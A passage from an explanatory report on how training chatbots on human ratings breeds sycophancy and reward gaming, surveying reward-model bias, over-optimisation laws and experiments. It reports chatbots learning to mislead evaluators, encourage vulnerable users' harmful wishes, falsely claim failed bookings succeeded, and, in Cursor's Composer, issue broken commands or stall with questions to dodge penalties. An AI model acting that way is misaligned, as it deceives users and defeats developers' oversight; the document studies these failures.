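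If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is 0.2. In the star example, the same gap raised agreement from 20% to 83% at $\beta = 15$.

This bias favours whatever the user believes, so $B$ can be positive both for users who believe a claim and for users who deny it. Including equal numbers of each in the data therefore won't remove the bias.

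$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most mixed pairs. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 20% endorse something so absurd that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is −0.10 because the lopsided losses count heavily. By the mean-gap rule, agreement should fall. If all the corrections have the same reward, it falls only while $\beta$ is below about 0.06. Above that, the chatbot shifts from absurd answers to plausible ones and agrees more often than it did before optimisation.

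Real raters won't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the gap can be negative even when $B$ is positive. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can't happen if $B$ is large enough compared with the model's average error. For example, if all real and predicted win rates in mixed pairs are between 10% and 90%, a $B$ of 0.2 guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

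### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They added user pressure to factual quiz questions. The user either suggested an answer or asked whether the chatbot was sure of its first reply. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

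The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different chatbot. As the theory predicts, increasing $N$ raised agreement on prompts with a positive gap and lowered it on those with a negative gap. The same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, so this test mainly shows that a gap measured on one chatbot's answers carries over to another's. It doesn't show that biased raters caused the gap.

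The 30–40% figure is also uncertain. The two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the paper acknowledges that reward models may simply give higher scores to an encouraging tone. Some of the prompts contain no mistake. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer.

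In another comparison, a chatbot agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before. This result covers the full set of prompts, and corrections scored higher than agreement on most of them, so the number of prompts favouring each response can't explain the increase. The score gaps may have been larger on the prompts where agreement scored higher, or the reward used to train that chatbot may have favoured agreement more than the three reward models did.

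*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds much bigger differences between reward models. It tested five of them on four sets of questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it switched to the user's answer between 11.7% and 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Size seemed to help within one family of models. On school maths problems, the version with 0.6 billion parameters switched 60% of the time and the one with 8 billion switched 25%, and the larger one also did better on the other three sets.

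### Are biased raters the cause?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that these gaps come mainly from raters who like flattery. In two of the three datasets of human comparisons it examined, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, people often preferred the more validating answer. In the third, Community Alignment, they often preferred the less validating one. But in many of the cases where people preferred validation, agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. Preferred answers in the first two datasets were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, and in the third there was almost no difference.

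A slight preference can still matter, as the 55% example shows. The paper also suggests that a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general if it is trained on many cases where people rightly prefer an answer that agrees with a correct user. This could produce a reward gap even if the raters had no bias, and a developer could probably shrink the gap by collecting more comparisons in which the user is wrong. The mixed-pair theory leaves out this kind of generalisation because it assumes that the reward model can fit each prompt separately.

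The answers that people compare may also matter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the choice of model that generates the preference data can make the trained model more sycophantic, even if the data are neutral. Sycophancy is measured as how often the trained model abandons a correct answer to a factual multiple-choice question when challenged, across 11 kinds of challenge.

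These explanations can all be true at once. Researchers could separate them by training reward models on the same answers with two sets of labels, one from ordinary raters and one from people who had checked the facts. If the gap disappeared with the second set, rater bias would be the likely cause. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

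### What a coarse scale adds

None of this requires ratings to be coarse, because raters can favour flattery on a scale with any number of points. But the threshold model does predict how coarseness changes what training rewards. The derivation below is original to this report and assumes that raters use the same thresholds and have the same amount of noise for every prompt.

Let the latent score be $s = u + b$, as before. On any scale, the probability of each rating depends only on $s$, so the average rating is some increasing function $h(s)$. A small increase in quality raises the average by $h'(s)$ times its size, and an equal increase in flattery raises it by the same amount, whether the scale has two points, five or a hundred. If a flattering answer beats an honest one on one scale, it does so on every scale, given enough ratings, so switching to a finer scale won't make a chatbot prefer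 the honest answer to that prompt.

This argument applies to any two answers to the same prompt, but the order of averages over groups of answers can change because $h$ is curved. Suppose every agreeing answer has a latent score of 0.9, while half the corrections score 0 and half score 2. The corrections have the higher average latent score, at 1.0, but on the tenant's five-star scale they average 3.99 stars and the agreeing answers 4.11, because the top of the scale limits how many stars the best corrections can get. If the developer uses average stars as the reward, the mean gap favours agreement. A reward model that estimates the thresholds would avoid this mistake.

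Coarseness has a larger effect when training trades off one prompt against another. The gain from improving an answer slightly is proportional to $h'(s)$, which is largest when the answer is near a threshold and almost zero when it is far from every threshold. Suppose training can either partly repair a dangerous answer, raising its latent score from −5 to −3, or add some flattery to an ordinary answer, raising its score from 0 to 0.3. The table uses the tenant's thresholds and assumes she gives a thumbs up to any answer she would rate at least 4 stars.

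| What the developer uses as the reward | Gain from repairing the dangerous answer | Gain from flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Exact latent score | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Average star rating | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Share of thumbs up | 0.0006 | 0.12 |

The repair raises the latent score nearly seven times as much as the flattery does. But the flattery raises average stars six times as much as the repair does, and thumbs up about 200 times as much, because the dangerous answer is still so bad after the repair that almost everyone puts it in the lowest category.

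Coarse ratings favour any change that moves answers across a threshold, whether it's flattery or an honest improvement. Flattery may be the easiest way to cross one.

Rewards based on latent scores from a threshold or Bradley–Terry model work better than rewards based on average ratings, but they can still understate the worst errors, as in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example.

The lowest category hides only errors that raters recognise as bad. If raters miss a dangerous error, they may give the answer a 4 or a 5. This is rater bias, and adding categories at the bottom of the scale would not reveal it.

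### What more ratings can fix

More ratings reduce random errors but not bias, and training can magnify even a small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of a bias that raises the probability of preferring one kind of answer from 50% to 53%. In a Bradley–Terry model, this is a score difference of 0.12. If the two kinds of answer start out equally common, the favoured kind makes up 65% of answers at $\beta = 5$ and 86% at $\beta = 15$.

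*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) used simulated raters to test how different kinds of faulty ratings affect a system that learns to predict ratings from the scores of several AI judges. Some random noise did little damage to the predictions, but they got much worse when many raters were consistently too generous or too strict, and worse still when raters used only a narrow part of the scale. These distortions are closer to differences in thresholds than to a liking for flattery, so the experiment supports only the general point that consistent errors do more damage than random ones.

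Random errors cause a different problem, *reward over-optimisation*. The reward model's scores are only estimates, and if training pushes too hard towards answers with high scores, it starts to select answers that the model has overrated. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and trained smaller "proxy" models on comparisons it had labelled.

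As they optimised a chatbot against a proxy, the gold score first rose, then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = a/2c$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A similar formula, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$, worked for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing.

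Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the shortfall. The first is that the highest proxy scores are partly due to luck. If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, follow a normal curve and vary as much as quality does, only half of any gain in proxy score is real. But true quality still rises, so this kind of luck can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, which is that the proxy is scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and a proxy that has learned this will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping.

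We can add rater bias to the calculation of luck. If quality, bias and noise are independent and have equal variance, a third of any gain in the learned reward is a gain in quality. Unlimited ratings would remove the noise and raise that share to half, but the other half would still be bias.

Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out rater bias. They list this as their main limitation, since labels can also differ from what people intend. If the gold model scored flattery highly, a more flattering chatbot would count as a success. Most later experiments on over-optimisation also use a gold model and have the same limitation.

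### Later work on over-optimisation

The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, such as DPO.

Collecting new labels as the chatbot changes helps more. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small chatbot in four rounds, collecting new gold labels for its latest answers each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank, especially when they kept all the old labels and restarted each round from the original chatbot. Improvements slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Chatbots that continued training from an over-optimised version had trouble recovering.

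Another remedy is to combine several reward models, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). This works best when the models make different mistakes. If they all learn from the same raters, they will share those raters' biases.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

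$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Letting the policy move further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that, the developer risks optimising the reward model's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of $\log M$ by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula closely fitted the peak gold scores, both for best-of-N and for the exponential reweighting that Shapira and colleagues analyse. It still fitted well after random noise reversed about a third of the labels. In several tests, though, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well.

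Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. Suppose the original policy gives a certain useless answer one time in a million, and the reward for that answer is 1,000 points too high. A new policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08. A policy that exploits rarer and larger errors in the same way can achieve an enormous reward without being any more useful than the original.

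Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The two public reward models they examined mostly appeared to have light-tailed scores. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case. Average star ratings are bounded, since no answer can average more than 5, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit.

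Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about much more capable AI systems that pursue a fixed goal in a complex environment. They argue that such systems tend to cause catastrophes if the goal is slightly wrong, but that limiting their capabilities by the right amount can lead to good outcomes. The simplest such limit for best-of-N is a smaller $N$. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), theoretical work has shown that a large $N$ leads to over-optimisation when the reward model has a fixed amount of error.

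Optimising against ratings can favour pleasing the rater even without extreme errors. In the star example, no answer scores more than 4.2 and the reward model predicts every rating perfectly, but the chatbot still ends up agreeing with 83% of users' mistakes. The KL divergence at that point is 0.93, less than best-of-N can reach with 6 draws.

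## What happened when models were trained on people's ratings?

Most of the evidence so far concerns ratings and reward models, not the chatbots that training produces. To find out whether training teaches a model to please its raters, researchers need a measure of quality that wasn't used in training. Such a measure is easier to get in an experiment than in a product.

### Approval rises and correctness doesn't

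In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model received a long passage and a question, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a second model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

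The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a general reward model trained on comparisons of chatbots' answers by users of the website Chatbot Arena. The other came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about passages like these. For programming they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but the programming reward did not use human ratings directly.

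Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for an argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
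|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but a developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems doesn't explain the rise.

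In the second row, people's verdicts were worse than chance. If about half the answers were correct throughout, the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts together imply that approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 points and approval of correct ones fell by about 10, leaving the arguments for wrong answers more convincing than those for correct ones.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and found that before training, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was plausible. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of those in the dataset. The model's attempt at the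 same problem before training passed 58%, but the evaluator rejected it because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Even so, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained than before.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct, then had people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than before. The misleading behaviour can therefore be attributed to the reward, since the rest of the training method was the same. Ignoring raters altogether also had a drawback, because the reward took no account of the quality of explanations, and in the question task many of them left people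 unsure.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had planned to build on the experiment and became suspicious when the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, always A or always B.

The code turned out to cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), although the passages average about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself.

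The underlying preference here is mostly for correct answers, but a reward model without access to the passage has almost no way to judge correctness. It can still distinguish a fluent argument from a clumsy one. The model being trained could seldom find the right answer, so writing more persuasively was nearly the only way to increase its reward.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward model. With roughly the original code, the reward again rose during training while accuracy fell. They then switched to a newer Llama model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but some of the original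 result may have depended on the older model.

The original researchers said the missing information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long document either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper didn't mention it and presented the setup as standard practice. The people who judged the final outputs had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the raters they stood in for.

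The challenge also has gaps, since it covers only one of the three setups and nobody repeated the human evaluation. Even with a model that is right 72% of the time, people might approve the wrong answers more often than they would have before training. The idea that the shortened passages left nothing to learn is also hard to reconcile with the original finding that correctness rose under a correctness reward, presumably on the same passages.

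The programming result looks more reliable because the reward at least checked whether the program worked on easy cases. But the result has a similar flaw. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how much the incentive affects models when paid annotators give the feedback and developers set up the training properly. Carroll had himself co-led a study of the same incentive with feedback from users.

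### Thumbs from simulated users

That study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is as old as the first experiment and also used small models. The researchers imitated a company that keeps retraining a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version and rated it, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings.

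Other language models played the users, with instructions that made their feedback exploitable in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Help with a booking | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
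| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These settings cover the three sources of bias described earlier. The therapy and political users enjoyed agreement, the booking users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and the advice-seekers rated the responses before any long-term harm appeared.

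The chatbot started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to be safe. At first, it rarely did anything harmful except in some of the advice conversations. Although KTO can only reinforce answers that the chatbot happens to produce, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

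Williams and colleagues varied the share of users in the therapy setting who gave exploitable feedback, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone does. The other users rewarded sensible advice. Each user had a short background description, which portrayed the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned the same behaviour when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

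The theory of reweighting explains why 2% is enough. Training reweights answers separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes what the chatbot knows about the user. If the chatbot can recognise the vulnerable users, its answers to them don't depend on the rewards from the other 98%. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from but doesn't change which answers that group rewards most.

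This kind of targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users are exploitable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with them. The chatbot trained with that share of exploitable users also scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Paid annotators are probably harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

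### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, taken from two public sets of human comparisons, into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded the problem was solved.

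They then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The filter missed this more often than it missed the false claims. A real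 user would probably miss it too, but would eventually discover a false claim when they found they had no ticket.

The main limitation is that no real people gave ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on exploitable feedback does to a model, but not how many people give such feedback. The researchers argue that a small minority is enough to cause the problem. Anthropic's data make it plausible that such a minority exists, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked giving them false beliefs.

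### Customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a different kind of approval, that of a simulated audience. Two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, election messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the texts for false claims.

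| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's abstract reports relative changes, which make the effect sound larger. For example, the 189% rise in social media disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs some gains in approval with increases in deception from a different model or training method.

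El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This is good evidence that approval from simulated customers can carry over to human ones. Most of the model's advantage must have come from changes in the writing other than increased misrepresentation, which had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to account for a 56% win rate.

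AI judges can also reward agreement without anyone intending it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a language model wrote marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the instructions favoured the value, 36.9% when they favoured its opposite and 37.9% when they were neutral.

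These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to produce them. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. However, the gap between the first two figures was still growing when training ended, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers didn't train a model on the human comparisons they had examined, so it is unclear how much sycophancy those would have produced.

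### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

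OpenAI reported on 2 May that the update had made several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

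An invented example shows how a modest extra reward could do this. Suppose an honest answer gets 1 point more than a flattering one from the main reward but 2 points less from thumbs ratings, and training uses a weighted average of the two. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 5$, the flattering answer comes up less than 1% of the time when thumbs have no weight, 12% of the time at a weight of 20%, and 73% of the time at 40%. A developer who tested a weight of 20% would see little wrong, but any other change that weakened the main reward could then make the flattering answer more likely than the honest one.

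The thumbs signal is a suspected contributor, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was one. The account doesn't describe a version trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs signal, so its effect can't be isolated.

OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later tests in *From Preference Data to Personalization* make a broader effect more plausible. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, without any further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so ordinary use of memory may well have less effect.

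The account is more conclusive about why testing failed. The update did well in offline evaluations, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. It also did well in A/B tests, which gave a small share of users the new version. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, so a model that had learned to exploit those ratings would have scored better on that part of the test. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

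The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions isolates the effect of user feedback much better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on a reward model that predicts whether a message will receive a "Love" reaction. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users of Meta's chatbot were then randomly assigned one of the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

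| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received, compared with the first version | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because assignment was random, training on predicted hearts almost certainly caused the increase in hearts. The increase is tiny in absolute terms. Only about 1 message in 1,000 got a heart to begin with, so a 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The estimate of the smaller gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%.

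According to the paper's summary, the model gained up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That fits the middle row better than the last one, where the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The score came from another reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so it has its own biases, but annotators' priorities had clearly diverged from what users gave hearts to.

The most visible effect of training on hearts was that the chatbot said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

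This failure differs from flattery. Users did like the goodbyes they gave hearts to, but the reward model learned when people give hearts and so rewarded ending conversations. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at the old rate, they would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28-point increase.

Han and colleagues think a change of tone explains most of the remaining increase in hearts. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer. Among the main uses, the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer tone may be just what people want in those conversations, but uncritical support can also do harm there. The experiment didn't measure whether the chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often. There is some cause for concern, because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers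 from non-factual ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. Users whose first-day rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. This is a correlation between users, and people who like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to return. It doesn't show that training the chatbot to get more hearts would make users more likely to return.

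### From ratings to behaviour

Developers are still interested in learning from users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for training on ordinary conversations, including users' complaints, and predicts large gains if a deployed model keeps learning this way. Two companies have reported doing something similar with signals other than ratings.

Slingshot AI makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things that Ash's users might do after a reply, such as agree, complain, report an insight or come back days later. They used its predictions to choose between candidate replies in simulated conversations. A separate model estimated how likely the user was to return.

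When Zhu and colleagues chose replies only for how much users would agree with the chatbot, they got 95% of the gain in predicted return that they got from a mixture of 26 signals. With that kind of objective, users showed fewer signs of distress but also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers conclude that users were disclosing less, not feeling better. Choosing replies that would make users write more drew out distress and rumination, although either objective would have looked successful on its own measure.

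These results come from simulated users, but when the simulation and a live experiment both showed a significant difference between two versions, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time. Slingshot then trained Ash on the mixture of signals, and in a live A/B test more users came back and showed positive behaviours, such as those associated with progress in therapy. Too few users fill in the symptom questionnaires, so the company didn't measure symptoms. It also benefits commercially when people return.

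Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

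Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the model started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both tricks and changed the reward. Both exploited the way the company turned behaviour into a score, so neither had to fool a programmer.

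Jackson and colleagues argue that people with work to do are harder to cheat than a simulated test, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Whether a programmer keeps an edit is probably a better guide to what users want than a thumb or heart rating, because the programmer has had time to run the code. But programmers also keep code with mistakes that nobody has noticed.

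## What keeps the optimisation on the underlying preference?

A bias that raters share remains even if a developer collects more ratings, uses longer scales, or adds anchor items or questions about willingness to pay. To deal with it, the developer can change how people rate, correct the reward, limit the optimisation, or refuse to release a model that flatters too much.

### Who rates, and what they can check

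Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake because it sounds kinder or because the rater believes the same thing. People who rate answers to their own prompts nearly always share the prompt's mistakes, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that chatbots would become less sycophantic if other people did the rating.

Suppose raters who share a user's mistaken belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose that answer 30% of the time. If only users who hold the belief do the rating, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. In a random sample where 30% of raters hold the belief, it wins only 45%, and the reward model will favour the correction. But if 70% hold the belief, the agreeing answer still wins 65%. Using raters other than the user would therefore help more with unusual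 mistakes than with common ones, and it wouldn't stop an answer from winning because it sounds kind.

The three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* allow a rough comparison. The last column shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one when the user made a mistaken moral or personal claim.

| Dataset | Who rates | Chose the more agreeable answer when the two differed | Margin for agreeing with mistaken moral claims |
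|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 59% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they wrote the request | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, chosen to study diverse values | 52% | −2.3 points |

Chatbot Arena's users, who judge answers to their own questions, had by far the strongest preference for answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, and any of these could explain the gap. Raters who didn't ask the question also know less about what the user wanted.

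Helping raters check answers reduces the bias more directly. In the earlier star example, answers that agree with a user's error average 4.2 stars and corrections average 4.0, but people who knew the facts would give the agreeing answers only 3. If one rater in six discovers the error, the agreeing answers' average drops to 4.0, the same as corrections. If one in three does, it drops to 3.8, and strong optimisation ($\beta = 15$) cuts agreement from 20% to about 1%. If only one in ten does, strong optimisation still raises agreement to 45%. A chatbot trained this way would stop making the mistakes that raters often catch but make more of the ones they usually miss.

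There is little evidence on how well this works with real raters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people could run their own tests, but the trained model's programs still misled them. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, restoring the missing passages raised accuracy, but models were doing the checking, not people.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

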